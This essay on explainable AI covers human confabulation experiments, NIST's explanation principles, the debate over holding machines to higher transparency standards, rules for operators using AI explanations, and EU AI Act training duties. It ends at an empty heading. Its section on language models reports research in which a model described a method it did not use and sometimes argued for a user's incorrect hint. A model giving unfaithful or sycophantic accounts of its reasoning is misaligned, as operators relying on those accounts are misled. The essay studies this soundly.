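Many of these experiments compared groups, which makes it hard to say which individuals gave a false reason. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, avoided this problem with a card trick. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. In some trials, the experimenter then handed participants the photograph they had chosen and asked why they chose it. In three of every 15 trials, the experimenter secretly handed them the rejected photograph instead.

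Participants noticed only 46 of the 354 swaps (13 per cent) at the time. Including swaps they mentioned only in an interview afterwards, they noticed no more than 26 per cent. Even people who had unlimited time and compared two very different faces noticed no more than 27 per cent at the time.

When people missed a swap, they generally explained why they had preferred the face they had actually turned down. Some reasons could only have come from the swapped photograph, as when someone who had picked a blonde woman said it was for her dark hair. Others fitted only the original choice, such as praise for a smile when the woman in the swapped photograph looked solemn. Independent raters found no difference in emotion, detail or certainty between explanations of swapped and real choices, so a listener could not have used confidence or detail to tell whether an explanation was true.

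The participants were mistaken about which face they had chosen and described the one in front of them, so the experiment does not show that they lacked good reasons for their original choices. Choosing a face also has no right answer and no consequences. A mechanic who had just stopped a pump would presumably notice if she found it running.

The effect extends beyond faces. In *Magic at the Marketplace*, Hall et al. (2010) had shoppers choose between two jams or two teas, then secretly switched the chosen one for the other. The shoppers detected no more than a third of the switches overall, and no more than half even when the flavours were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

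### Skill that is hard to put into words

The mechanic's case is different again, because she has a skill that she can't describe but doesn't give a false reason. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), summarises research on such skills. As people become expert, more of their thinking becomes automatic and drops out of awareness, which makes it harder to explain. People recognise faces, for example, but are inaccurate about which features they use.

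Having to explain a decision can also make it worse. People are usually poor at judging directly whether someone is lying. They can do better on indirect tasks where they don't have to decide between truth and lie, which suggests that deliberating makes their judgements less accurate. If the same is true when the mechanic judges pumps by ear, requiring her to justify every warning in writing could make her warnings less accurate.

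Her supervisor can still check whether her warnings are reliable, without relying on her explanations, by comparing them with what the workshop finds inside the pumps. This test is the best support for the premise that people can have good reason to rely on decisions nobody can explain, but it applies only to people whose results somebody has checked.

### NIST's four principles

In the NIST report, Phillips and colleagues propose four principles for AI systems that have to be explainable, then ask how well people meet the same principles when they explain their own decisions.

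| Principle | Requirement for an AI system | Findings about people |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | It supplies evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes | People can give many kinds of reasons, but doing so may disrupt skilled judgement |
| Meaningful | The intended audience understands the explanation | Jurors often misunderstand forensic scientists |
| Explanation accuracy | The explanation correctly reflects how the system reached its output | People invent reasons and don't realise it |
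| Knowledge limits | The system operates only in the conditions it was designed for, and when it is confident enough | People misjudge their general ability, but have some sense of when a particular decision is wrong |

"Explanation accuracy" is another name for faithfulness.

Phillips and colleagues conclude that people have "only limited ability" to meet the principles, but their evidence on knowledge limits is more favourable. People are bad at saying how they compare with others, but their confidence in a single decision predicts better than chance whether it is right. An operator can therefore usefully treat a colleague's "I'm fairly sure" differently from "I'm guessing".

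Rachel Haga and Brian Vickers of the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a US research organisation, objected to the comparison in a 2020 draft of the report. In their entry on NIST's *Comment Template for First Public Draft*, they wrote that the draft did not say why people would be a useful baseline, or how anyone could measure an AI system against them. They also wrote that it dwelt on human weaknesses and mixed research on novices with research on experts. They recommended cutting the comparison or, failing that, comparing AI systems with people whose job is to explain complicated things, such as teachers and journalists.

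NIST kept the comparison in its final report, suggesting that it could help researchers develop benchmarks and understand how people and machines work together, but still gave no way to measure people against machines. The IDA's objection is therefore still persuasive. People's failure to meet a standard doesn't show that the standard is too high for machines. For example, the fact that drivers sometimes fall asleep doesn't make it acceptable for brakes to fail occasionally.

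The comparison does at least show that "as good as a human explanation" would be a poor target for a designer who wants faithful explanations. In NIST's announcement of the draft, Phillips said he didn't think anyone yet knew the right benchmarks.

### The dispute over a double standard

Three experiments by Bonezzi and colleagues (2022) suggest that people demand less transparency from human decision-makers than from algorithms. According to a summary by Young (2022) for the British Psychological Society, the team's explanation is that people wrongly believe they understand how other people decide.

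Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018) argue in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* that this double standard is hard to justify. They support a legal right to an explanation of an algorithm's decision, but they oppose the assumption that a good explanation must show the system's inner workings, since nobody expects this of a judge. A judge can list the factors behind a sentence, but nobody can observe how the judge decided the weight of each one. A judge may even decide on a fair outcome first and look for a precedent afterwards.

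Zerilli and colleagues borrow a distinction from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that people can explain behaviour in terms of physics, design, or beliefs and desires. If Mary stays at home on Saturday night, the useful explanation is that she overspent last week and is saving for a house. Describing the state of her neurons would not help anyone understand her decision. Zerilli and colleagues think explanations of algorithms should be similar in kind. An insurer could tell a driver which factors counted against them, or that they would have got the cheapest rate if no more than 10 per cent of their driving had been at night.

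In 2018 a UK House of Lords committee said that a system with a substantial effect on someone's life should not be used unless it could give "a full and satisfactory explanation" of its decisions. Zerilli and colleagues warn that this requirement could keep the most accurate systems out of the fields that would benefit most. They would instead set the standard according to the stakes, whether a person or a machine makes the decision. But if AI could become far more accurate and less biased than people, they think a stricter standard for AI would probably be justified.

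One difficulty with their proposal is that somebody still has to check that an explanation is faithful, even when everyday terms spare the reader the technical details. A statement that night driving raised the premium, for example, is a claim about how the system works. If the driver stops driving at night and the premium stays the same, the explanation was false, however natural it sounded.

Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, defend a double standard. Their main example is the software behind the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. Investigators most needed to know that its design depended on a single sensor. That fact is missing if we say only that the software "believed" the plane was climbing too steeply and "decided" to push the nose down. Günther and Kasirzadeh accept that human behaviour can also need an explanation based on design, for example when a neurological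 disorder makes someone swear involuntarily. But engineers can usually inspect and change a machine's design more easily than anyone can inspect or change a brain. People are also more responsible for machines than for brains, because they built the machines.

They add that some systems have no workable explanation in terms of beliefs. They imagine an image classifier that looks for dogs using features such as

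x₁⁷ · (1/x₂³) · x₄ · ∛x₅

where each x is the colour value of a pixel. Nobody can translate this into a belief like "dogs have four legs". A readable explanation could only approximate it, and might not be faithful.

The aircraft example is convincing mainly as an argument about engineers and investigators. A pilot whose plane is diving needs to know that the software exists, what it does when a sensor fails and how to switch it off. The argument about pixels supports a higher standard less strongly. Publishing a formula that means nothing to anyone doesn't make the system easier to understand, and testing the system on more pictures would probably be a better use of the time.

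### Differences between relying on people and relying on machines

Much of this dispute depends on the claim that unexplained decisions are no worse from a machine than from a person. There are several reasons to doubt this comparison, though some favour the machine.

Hill argues in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics* that the hidden processes behind human decisions are stable, similar from person to person and relatively safe, while those of AI systems change quickly and vary widely. A supervisor doesn't know how the mechanic recognises a bad bearing, but can be confident that she doesn't base her diagnosis on the time of day. Hill adds that human racism is at least familiar, whereas an AI system could develop forms of discrimination that nobody has learned to look for.

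Hill may overstate how safe human thinking is, but the difference matters to operators. When a colleague leaves something out of an explanation, the listener can infer it from ordinary knowledge of people. Doing the same with a machine's explanation can lead the listener to infer something untrue.

A track record can partly make up for this. Suppose the mechanic makes n calls without an error, and those calls are a fair sample of her work. If her true error rate is p, the chance of such a run is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5 per cent when p is about 3/n. After 300 correct calls, her supervisor can therefore be fairly confident that her error rate is below 1 per cent. She might need years to make 300 calls, whereas a machine can be tested on 300 past cases in minutes if somebody knows the right answers.

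However, the machine's test record covers only the version and kinds of cases tested. An update can suddenly invalidate part of that record, while a mechanic's hearing seldom changes that fast. Where conditions are stable and testing is thorough, a record can justify relying on a machine without an explanation, which is close to Wood's argument for predictability.

Accountability is another difference. A supervisor can discipline or dismiss a careless mechanic, but a machine has nothing to lose. Zerilli and colleagues reply that people need such penalties because they can have bad motives, and machines don't. This is a fair reply if accountability is only meant to encourage good behaviour, but after an accident people also want someone to answer for what happened. That may be the operator who accepted the AI's advice, who will need a better justification than "the system recommended it".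 A good one might be that the system had a strong record on similar pumps and a second sensor agreed with it, which the operator could say without knowing the full process behind the alarm.

Machines can also repeat an error on a much larger scale. Zerilli and colleagues point out that some people's decisions, such as those of a supreme court, affect millions too, and that high stakes call for more transparency in either case. But machines tend to repeat exactly the same mistake. If two mechanics each misjudge one pump in ten, and their mistakes are independent, they will both misjudge the same pump only one time in a hundred. Two copies of a fixed model with the same error rate will both be wrong one time in ten, so the second copy is useless as a second opinion. Finding the cause of a machine's error is therefore more worthwhile, because engineers can then correct it in every copy.

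The strongest reason to ask more of machines is that people can experiment on them. An engineer who suspects that the pump alarm depends on the time of day can rerun the same readings with the clock set to noon and see whether the alarm still sounds. Nobody can do this with the mechanic, because she will remember her earlier answer. Nisbett and Wilson had to compare groups of people partly because they could not repeat one person's decision with only one thing changed.

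Günther and Kasirzadeh argue that decisions should be as transparent as reasonable effort can make them. If so, it is fair to expect more transparency from machines than from people simply because more is feasible. Suppliers and engineers should do most of the extra work, since an operator responding to an alarm has no time for experiments.

### Language models' accounts of themselves

Language models explain themselves in ordinary sentences, as people do, and some of their explanations fail in a similar way. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) examines the computations inside the company's model Claude. When Claude added 36 and 59, one part of the computation estimated the answer while another worked out its last digit. But when asked how it had got 95, Claude described the method children learn at school, adding the ones and carrying the 1.

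The model described a correct way to do the sum, but not the way it had used. Anthropic suggests that Claude learned to explain arithmetic from text written by people, but had to develop its own way of doing it. This resembles Nisbett and Wilson's theory that people explain their own actions using common beliefs about causes. But those beliefs come from long experience of people, and a language model applies them to a machine that may work quite differently. Its explanation could therefore be less reliable than a person's, even if it sounds the same.

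The false account of addition was harmless, because the answer was right and anyone can check it. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* also reports a more worrying result. When researchers gave Claude a hard mathematics problem with an incorrect hint, it sometimes produced a plausible argument that agreed with the user instead of working through the problem logically. An operator who asks, "It's the bearing, isn't it?" could get a well-written case for the bearing just because the question suggested it.

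*State over Tokens* (2025) documents omissions in models' step-by-step reasoning. These are just as hard to spot, because the reasoning still looks complete when it leaves out an influence.

In their 2026 trial, Everett and colleagues found a related problem in conditions closer to ordinary work. The AI was more likely to repeat a physician's diagnoses if it was given them first. It could give sound medical reasons for every diagnosis on its list, and a reader would still not know how much the physician's answers had influenced the list.

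The model in the addition research is old, and newer ones may describe their arithmetic differently. But a model can become better at solving problems, and at writing convincing explanations, without becoming better at reporting how it solved them. Anthropic's researchers could detect the mismatch only because they looked inside the model. They also acknowledged that they did not understand how models do most things, so operators cannot yet use this kind of check as a routine safeguard.

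### Three possible conclusions

On this evidence, operators and regulators should ask for less explanation only from systems that people have good independent reasons to trust. The experiments show that human explanations are unreliable, but a supervisor who relies on the mechanic is relying on her record and on the many things people have in common, not on her explanations. A new AI system has neither, so if it also offers no explanation, the operator has very little basis for trusting it.

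Another conclusion is that people should ask a machine for a justification (a reason to think its answer is right) instead of a causal history (an account of how it arrived at the answer). Nisbett and Wilson quote the mathematician Henri Poincaré, who recalled that an important idea came to him as he stepped onto an omnibus, with nothing in his earlier thoughts seeming to lead to it. Other mathematicians could check whether the idea was true even though he could not explain where it came from.

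This conclusion is well supported when the operator can check the justification, as with the logic questions used by Cohen and colleagues. A written argument could help with those questions whether or not it matched the model's own process. The conclusion has less support for tasks like those of Marusich and colleagues, where people could not confirm the answer.

A justification that nobody can check may only make people feel better about the answer. Riedl (2019), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, observes that people accept each other's after-the-fact reasons while knowing that these are not exact accounts of what happened in the brain. He describes training a second model to turn a system's internal state into the sort of reason a person would give. These generated reasons increased trust and comfort among non-experts. Riedl asks how incorrect reasons would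 affect operators' trust, and the experiments on persuasive explanations give cause for concern.

A good justification can't entirely replace a causal history. Operators can often manage with a justification for the case in front of them, but engineers need the causal history to predict what will go wrong next.

The remaining conclusion is that operators should learn to treat an explanation as testimony, which is evidence that could be mistaken. This fits the evidence better than the other two conclusions, because people and language models can both give fluent, detailed accounts of themselves that are false. It also doesn't require settling whether machines or people are more transparent. An operator would give an explanation more weight if its source had a good record and independent evidence supported it.

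Baber, McCormick and Apperly (2022), in *A Human-Centred Process Model for Explainable AI*, suit this approach by describing explanation as an exchange in which the person receiving it can dispute which facts matter and why, or ask what would happen if one of them were different. They found that few AI systems allowed this. Today's chatbots do, but questioning one differs from questioning a witness because its replies come from the same source as the original answer, and it may change its account to agree with the person asking. An operator who wants to test an AI's explanation of a pump alarm will usually learn more by checking the pump than by questioning the AI.

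The experiments on human self-knowledge don't show that people can learn to handle explanations in this way. Baber and colleagues describe an earlier study in which people managing road traffic chose their own response, compared it with a computer's suggestion and decided whether to change it. Despite making this comparison every time, they often failed to notice when the computer was referring to a different slip road, and they tended to treat its suggestions as something to confirm. Baber and colleagues think this is a particular problem when a system is right more than 80 per cent of the time but not always, because users then have to examine every suggestion closely to find the few that are wrong.

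## Principles for how operators should use explanations

An operator who treats an explanation as testimony still has to decide how to act on it. Most published principles give little direct help with that decision because they are meant for the people who build explanations. For example, "include examples of failures" is a principle for designers, and operators may never open even excellent examples. A principle for using explanations would be "look at a second sensor before shutting down the pump."

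### Principles for designers

*Increasing the Value of XAI for Users* (Hoffman, Miller and colleagues, 2023) presents twelve principles as guidance for developers. Three of them concern how to run experiments. An earlier paper, *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Veinott and colleagues, 2021), gives a similar list. Four people worked on both papers, and both drew on DARPA-funded research, so their agreement is not independent support. Four of their ideas are still useful to operators.

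One principle is that explanation should continue for as long as someone uses a system. Operators may want to revisit an old case or see what happens when they alter one, and they need new explanations when the system changes. But once they understand a routine alarm, they don't need to read the same reasons each time it goes off.

Another principle is that operators should explain the system's behavior to themselves. People work out their own account of how a system behaves whatever it displays, and Hoffman and colleagues think explanations should help them do this. An operator can do it deliberately by saying why the alarm sounded and predicting what would have silenced it. The prediction is important because a wrong one can show the operator that the reason was bad. The students in the hotel-review study also explained the highlights to themselves, but they often made up the reasons.

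Hoffman and colleagues also describe a nutrition study in which some people saw an AI system's explanations without its recommendations. They made better decisions and learned more than people who saw the recommendations, with or without explanations. Presumably, having to reach the conclusion themselves made them think more.

Both papers also recommend learning from failures, especially in cases close to the limit of what the system can do. Hoffman and colleagues warn that failures may only frustrate people who don't yet know how the system normally behaves. A new operator should therefore see some ordinary alarms first.

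An explanation should suit the task and the moment. People mostly want one when something surprises them. Mueller and colleagues cite a study of a simulated diagnosis system in which explanations affected users' trust and satisfaction only at critical points, such as when the system was making errors. This is a good reason not to fill the screen with explanations, but surprise is an unreliable prompt for checking the system, because an operator who shares its mistake won't be surprised by it.

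In *Using Learning Theories to Evolve Human-Centered XAI*, Cortiñas-Lorenzo and Doherty (2023) go further and treat explanations as learning material. They want explanations to make people think, and would focus on cases where the effort is worthwhile. They suggest that people could sometimes learn enough from a statement of the system's limits, or from experimenting with it, without any account of its algorithm. They also warn that simplified explanations can make people think they understand when they don't. This is a position paper and reports no experiment of its own.

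### Guidance for operators and their employers

A few documents do address the use of explanations. Leslie, Burr and colleagues (2021), in *Human Rights, Democracy, and the Rule of Law Assurance Framework*, a proposal for the Council of Europe, list four topics that user training may cover:

- the basics of machine learning
- the limitations of the system
- the risks of trusting AI too much or too little
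- the system's role in helping people reach judgements, as opposed to replacing their judgement

Operators also need to know what to do with an explanation such as a heatmap. The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, recommends in *Task 5* that staff learn to judge which of the correlations behind an output matter in the case at hand, and combine them with what they know about the person affected. *Transparent AI* (Ramachandram, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) describes how this might work at a bank. A loan officer reads the AI's explanation, compares it with the usual lending criteria, and then follows, modifies or overrides the recommendation.

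The six rules below combine this guidance with findings from research. Only some of them have appeared in print in anything like this form.

| Rule for the operator | Published or inferred |
|---|---|
| Know which question the explanation answers | Inferred from the list of users' questions in Hoffman and colleagues |
| Treat the explanation as a claim, not as a sign of competence | Inferred from experiments; Ramachandram and colleagues recommend more generally that users learn to judge the quality of explanations |
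| Check it against something independent | Partly published: the ICO warns about staff who don't compare the system's results with other information, but extending this to explanations is an inference |
| Look for what it leaves out | Inferred; the nearest published advice is the ICO's, to combine the system's reasons with knowledge of the individual |
| Use it only within the system's known limits | Partly published: Leslie and colleagues and the ICO want users to learn the limits, but the restriction is an inference |
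| Be free to reject the advice, and record why | Published by Ramachandram and colleagues as advice to employers |

### Know which question the explanation answers

Hoffman and colleagues list 14 questions that can make people want an explanation, such as "What did it just do?" and "What can't it do?" A feature attribution answers few of them, because such explanations by default describe the model rather than the world, as *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) points out.

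An input can even be important to the model without having any connection to the fault. Suppose a compressor near the pump shakes the floor. The pump's sensor then records x₁ = b + f, where b is the vibration from the bearing and f is the vibration from the floor. A second sensor, on the floor itself, records x₂ = f. A good model subtracts one from the other:

x₁ − x₂ = b

Both sensors count equally in this calculation, so an attribution could rank floor vibration as highly as pump vibration. An operator who concluded from this that floor vibration was damaging the bearing might have the compressor moved unnecessarily. Afroogh and colleagues describe the same problem in lending, where a model may use a borrower's age only to correct its other variables.

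To test whether operators follow the rule, a trainer can show them an explanation and a list of questions, then ask which questions the explanation answers. The list should include some that it doesn't answer.

The rule is hardest to apply to explanations written by language models. "The alarm sounded because the bearing is worn" could be a claim about the pump, about what influenced the model, or both, and the operator can't tell which from the sentence.

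### Treat the explanation as a claim

Afroogh and colleagues quote an earlier study's conclusion that people take explanations as a general sign of competence instead of judging the content of each one. They also cite research in which people trusted explanations with no useful information about as much as genuine ones. In *The explanation makes sense* (2026), people judged news articles with an AI system's help, and the explanations made them more confident even when the AI's answer differed from the reference answer.

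Operators should not accept advice more readily just because it comes with an explanation. A trainer can measure whether they do by giving them the same advice with and without an empty explanation, such as "The readings matched a failure pattern." If they accept 70 per cent of the advice without the explanation and 80 per cent with it, its mere presence has raised acceptance by ten percentage points. Operators who follow the rule should show almost no difference.

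But suspicion can also make operators doubt good advice, as it did slightly among people with AI experience in the student drop-out experiment by Spillner and colleagues. An operator should give more credit to a system whose explanations have repeatedly proved correct when checked, because that record is much better evidence of competence than fluent writing.

### Check it against something independent

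Operators can end up reading an explanation instead of checking the advice itself. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), eye tracking suggested that people looked more at the explanation and less at the shift plan they were deciding about. They welcomed the explanations, but the explanations did not significantly change how often they accepted the advice or how confident they were.

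Comparing an explanation with other evidence can reveal errors. Sun reports that some people who assessed claims with an AI system's help found mistakes in its logic by noticing that its explanation did not match the evidence. But participants said they used the explanations less often when the system was wrong (48.1 per cent) than when it was right (55.5 per cent).

A check is useful only if its result is likely to differ when the system is wrong. Suppose 80 of every 100 pump alarms are real. A second sensor confirms 90 per cent of the real ones and 20 per cent of the false ones, which makes 72 real alarms and 4 false ones. A confirmed alarm is therefore real 95 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent (8 of 24) for an unconfirmed alarm. But if both sensors are on the same loose bracket, the second might confirm 90 per cent of the false alarms too. A confirmed alarm would then be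 real 80 per cent of the time, the same as before the check.

A trainer can include cases in which the explanation conflicts with another instrument, and record whether operators look at that instrument before they decide.

Checking an alarm isn't worth the time when the result wouldn't change what the operator should do. Suppose a missed failure costs £20,000 and a needless shutdown £5,000. If the second sensor does not confirm the alarm, there is still a one-in-three chance that the pump is failing. Keeping it running then costs about £6,700 on average (a third of £20,000), while shutting it down costs about £3,300 (two-thirds of £5,000). The operator should therefore shut it down whether or not the sensor confirms the alarm.

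Some explanations don't make an AI's answer easier to check. Fok and Weld compare two uses of highlighted text. A highlighted passage about Einstein can help a reader confirm where he was born. But highlighted praise in a film review doesn't show whether the whole review is positive, so the reader still has to read all of it.

### Look for what it leaves out

Explanations can be too incomplete to distinguish a right answer from a wrong one. Afroogh and colleagues describe a case in which an explanation method was used to justify two labels for a picture of a dog, "husky" and "flute". It gave almost the same explanation for both. An operator who saw only the "husky" explanation might have found it convincing.

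Operators are most likely to notice facts that the system never received, such as a pump repair made that afternoon. They are much less likely to notice that the system used information its explanation omits. A trainer can therefore test the rule by withholding an important fact from the system and seeing whether the operator asks about it.

Every explanation leaves something out, so an operator who wants to reject good advice can easily find an excuse. A short, fixed list for each type of equipment would limit this. For the pump, it might cover recent maintenance, changes in load and any instrument the system can't read.

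### Use it only within known limits

Operators need to know a system's limits, even though NIST's principle of "knowledge limits" applies to the system itself. A system may give confident advice about a new type of pump without any sign that the type is new to it.

The explanation itself can also be inaccurate. Afroogh and colleagues note that methods that explain a complex model with a simpler one tend to be less accurate near the model's decision boundary, where a small change in the input would change the output. Operators most want an explanation in these close cases.

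To test this rule, a trainer can include a few cases from outside the limits in an exercise, each with a confident explanation, and see whether operators refer them to someone else. In an emergency at night, there may be nobody to refer them to. The system's advice on such a case could still suggest what to inspect first, but the operator shouldn't act on it alone. The rule also fails if nobody has updated the list of limits for the current version of the system.

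### Be free to reject the advice, and record why

The ICO warns that staff may go along with a system because they fear being held liable for disagreeing with it. An operator with this fear can follow every other rule and still accept the system's output. Ramachandram and colleagues recommend that employers change their procedures to document how AI explanations influenced final decisions.

The record should cover some accepted advice as well as rejected advice. If rejecting an alarm requires a written reason but accepting one takes a single click, the extra work encourages operators to accept. A trainer can test the rule by giving operators wrong advice along with clear evidence against it. The operators should override the advice and name the evidence in their notes.

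Operators who are free to reject the system's advice can make results worse by rejecting it when it is right. In the earlier example of 100 pump warnings, operators A and B overrode the system equally often, but A's overrides raised accuracy and B's lowered it. When all mistakes are equally serious and there are only two options, overriding the system improves results only if more than half of the overrides are right. An employer needs the records to tell whether an operator's overrides help, and B needs more training before working without a second opinion.

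### When a wrong explanation is convincing and expected

The rules are most likely to fail when an explanation is wrong but the operator already believes it. Suppose the pump had a worn bearing last year and has started to vibrate again, so the operator suspects the bearing. The AI system recommends a shutdown to replace it, and writes that vibration has risen since Monday in the same way as before the last failure. In fact, someone has left a valve on the pump's inlet partly closed, and the pump is shaking because vapour bubbles are forming and collapsing inside it. The operator only needs to open the valve.

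Several of the rules barely help here. This type of pump is within the system's limits. The operator is free to reject the advice but doesn't want to. Treating the explanation as a claim stops the operator from trusting it just because it is well written, but the operator suspected the bearing before reading it. Deciding before seeing the advice wouldn't help either, because the operator would have reached the same conclusion.

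An independent check can still support a wrong explanation. A second vibration sensor would seem to confirm the explanation because the pump is vibrating, but either a worn bearing or a blocked inlet could cause that vibration. The operator needs a reading that differs between the two faults, such as inlet pressure. The explanation doesn't mention inlet pressure, but a fixed list of things to check could lead the operator to it.

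Afroogh and colleagues suggest asking, "Why might this AI recommendation be wrong?" The operator could answer by naming another fault that would produce the same readings, then finding a measurement that would distinguish the two faults.

Someone who agrees with the system is unlikely to ask that question unless required to. An employer could require a full check of one in ten alarms, chosen at random, including those where everyone agrees. If ten errors of this kind occurred in a year, the checks would catch only one on average. But they would have a 65 per cent chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of catching at least one, which could be enough to alert the plant to the problem.

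### Experts who trust what they already believe

The bearing example depends on an experienced operator, and experience may make this kind of mistake more likely. In *Is Ignorance Bliss?*, Han, Ektefaie and colleagues (2023) asked 22 computer science students and 22 doctors whether they would recommend various image-recognition models. For each model, participants saw a heatmap and a very high or very low score for the heatmap's faithfulness. The heatmap marked either the part of the image an expert would look at or an irrelevant part. The researchers invented the models and told participants that each was 97 per cent accurate.

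When people knew the subject, they recommended models whose heatmaps matched their own knowledge, largely regardless of the faithfulness score. Doctors did this with chest X-rays, and students did it with butterflies after the researchers taught them to tell males from females, so even a little new expertise was enough. People without the relevant knowledge tended to rely on the score, although not all of their results were statistically significant.

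The experts were partly right, since a doctor has good reason to reject a model if a faithful heatmap shows that it relies on the wrong part of an X-ray. Their mistake was to recommend models because the heatmaps looked right, even when those heatmaps had very low faithfulness scores. The non-experts did not necessarily have better judgment, since they had little except the score to go on, and few real systems display such a score.

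Other evidence suggests that people favour advice they agree with. *What's the Difference?* (2026) describes a study in which mental-health professionals and students made a preliminary diagnosis before seeing an AI recommendation. They trusted the recommendation more, and accepted it more often, when it matched their own diagnosis. But explanations may not cause this. *Designing Effective AI Explanations for Misinformation Detection* (2025) found no strong evidence that conflicting explanations strengthened people's existing beliefs. People generally kept to their first decision whichever explanations they saw.

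This objection is serious because experts may use their own beliefs as the "independent" check. Although their knowledge is evidence about the pump or the patient, it doesn't show that the system reasoned as they would. They should also count that knowledge only once, so an explanation that just repeats what they already thought gives them no reason to be more confident.

Ramachandram and colleagues conclude from Han and colleagues' study that all users should learn to evaluate faithfulness. Training alone can't achieve this because, as Jacovi and Goldberg argued, people can't judge faithfulness by reading an explanation, so the supplier would have to provide test results. A more practical safeguard is to have a second person judge some cases without seeing the explanation or the first person's opinion. Two experts with the same training may still make the same mistake, so this works best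 if the second person has a different background.

### The case for verification instead

Afroogh and colleagues, a group of about 50 researchers from universities and technology companies, propose abandoning the use of such explanations to build trust. They call it a false assumption that explanations can calibrate trust, or match it to the system's reliability. Their evidence includes a study of 457 clinicians, whose diagnoses became 9.1 percentage points less accurate when they used a biased AI system with explanations. The explanations did not help them recognise the bias.

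They propose that experts in each field test AI systems against established knowledge and real outcomes, and certify those that perform well. Other people could then rely on the certified systems without understanding them. Patients already do this with acetaminophen (paracetamol), which doctors have used safely for decades although nobody fully understands how it works.

They also argue that explaining one model with a simpler one is self-defeating. If the simpler model matches the original completely, the original was already understandable and needed no explanation. If it doesn't, people need a third model to explain how the first two are related, then a fourth, and so on. This argument doesn't show that incomplete explanations are useless. A map leaves out most of a city, but a visitor can use it without a second map that explains what is missing. Similarly, operators only need to understand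 a model well enough to make a better decision.

They anticipate the suggestion that experts could check the explanations instead, and argue that an expert who approves an unfaithful explanation only makes misinformation look more reliable. This is a strong argument against asking experts whether an explanation looks sensible, especially after the results of Han and colleagues, but a weaker one against asking them to test its claims.

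The best reply to the proposal as a whole is that certification applies to a system, while an operator handles one case at a time. A certified system that is right 95 per cent of the time still gives wrong advice in 5 cases out of 100, and the certificate doesn't show which 5. Doctors likewise watch how each patient responds to an approved drug.

Some explanations, such as the path drawn through a maze, make an answer easier to verify, so explanation and verification also don't have to compete. Afroogh and colleagues are largely right about feature attributions on tasks where the operator can't confirm the answer. In those cases, employers would do better to spend the money on testing the system with their own cases.

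An operator who uses an attribution only to decide what to inspect doesn't have to trust it. If it points to the wrong sensor, the operator usually wastes a few minutes. The harm is greater when it draws attention away from the real fault, as it did with the half-closed valve.

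## Legal and institutional duties to train operators

Operators can follow rules like these only if they have the training, time and authority to do so. Laws and government policies make this mostly the responsibility of the organisations that supply and use AI systems. The requirements range from training on a particular weapon to a few printed cautions.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 divides responsibility between the "provider", which develops a system or sells it under its own name, and the "deployer", the organisation that uses it. The Act uses "operator" to mean these businesses and others in the supply chain, not the employee who uses the system. The Act's strictest duties apply to high-risk systems, such as those that rank job applicants or assess creditworthiness.

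Article 13 requires providers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for deployers to interpret their output and use it appropriately. The instructions must give the system's accuracy, its limitations and any known circumstances that affect its accuracy. "Where applicable", they must also describe the system's ability to supply information that helps explain its output. A provider may therefore still comply if its system gives no reasons for individual outputs.

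Article 14 comes closest to requiring that people can use explanations. The provider must supply the system in a way that enables the people overseeing it to:

- understand its capacities and limitations
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly, using whatever interpretation tools are available
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- stop the system safely

The provider must make understanding possible, "as appropriate and proportionate", but doesn't have to show that any overseer has actually understood. Awareness of automation bias is also a weak goal, because a warning alone did little to help the students in Bahner and colleagues' spacecraft experiment.

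For remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd, Article 14 also requires at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority to separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. There are some exceptions for police and border authorities.

Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Because the article lists competence separately from training, a deployer whose staff have taken a course but still can't interpret the system has arguably not complied. But the article doesn't specify a course, a test or a pass mark. According to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, companies often point to an organisational chart and assume that is enough. A chart doesn't show whether the people with authority over the system can tell when it is wrong.

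The provider may have to help with the training. Article 9 includes "where appropriate, training to deployers" among the measures for managing a system's risks, so a provider could decide that written instructions are enough.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

Article 4 of the Act applies to all AI systems, not only high-risk ones. From February 2025 it required providers and deployers to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, "a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 (the Digital Omnibus on AI) weakened this duty from 27 July 2026. Providers and deployers must now take measures to "support the development" of AI literacy, but they don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. The regulation's preamble lists the burden on smaller companies as one reason for the change.

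The amendment changes less in practice than its wording suggests. The European Commission had already told employers, in its guidance on the original article, that they did not have to measure what their employees knew. Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, says in its guidance on the amended article that employers need neither a standard course nor a certificate. But it recommends keeping records, and warns that poor AI literacy can count as a breach of the duty of care, particularly if it leads to harm.

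General AI literacy only partly protects operators against wrong advice, so the delay to the high-risk rules probably affects them more. The Omnibus postponed Articles 13, 14 and 26 without otherwise changing them.

| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as hiring and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

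In December 2026, a European bank has to support its staff's general AI literacy, but the EU AI Act doesn't yet require it to put trained and competent people in charge of its credit-scoring system. Once the rules on this start to apply, they will cover systems already in use only if their design later changes significantly. A bank that installs a system in November 2027 and never significantly changes its design might therefore never have to comply. Public authorities, however, have until 2 August 2030 to bring their existing systems into compliance.

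The Omnibus also moved machinery to a part of the Act where Articles 13, 14 and 26 don't apply directly. The Commission can write similar requirements into machinery law. If the alarm system on the chemical plant's cooling pump counts as a safety component of the pump, its operators may have to rely on machinery law for protection. For medical devices and some other products, the Commission can limit Articles 13 and 14 where product law already gives equal protection, but this power doesn't cover the deployer's duties in Article 26.

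Employers also lack detailed guidance on how to comply. A timeline by the European Parliament's research service, updated in October 2026, lists only one finished technical standard for high-risk systems, which covers quality management. The others are still in development.

### Military rules

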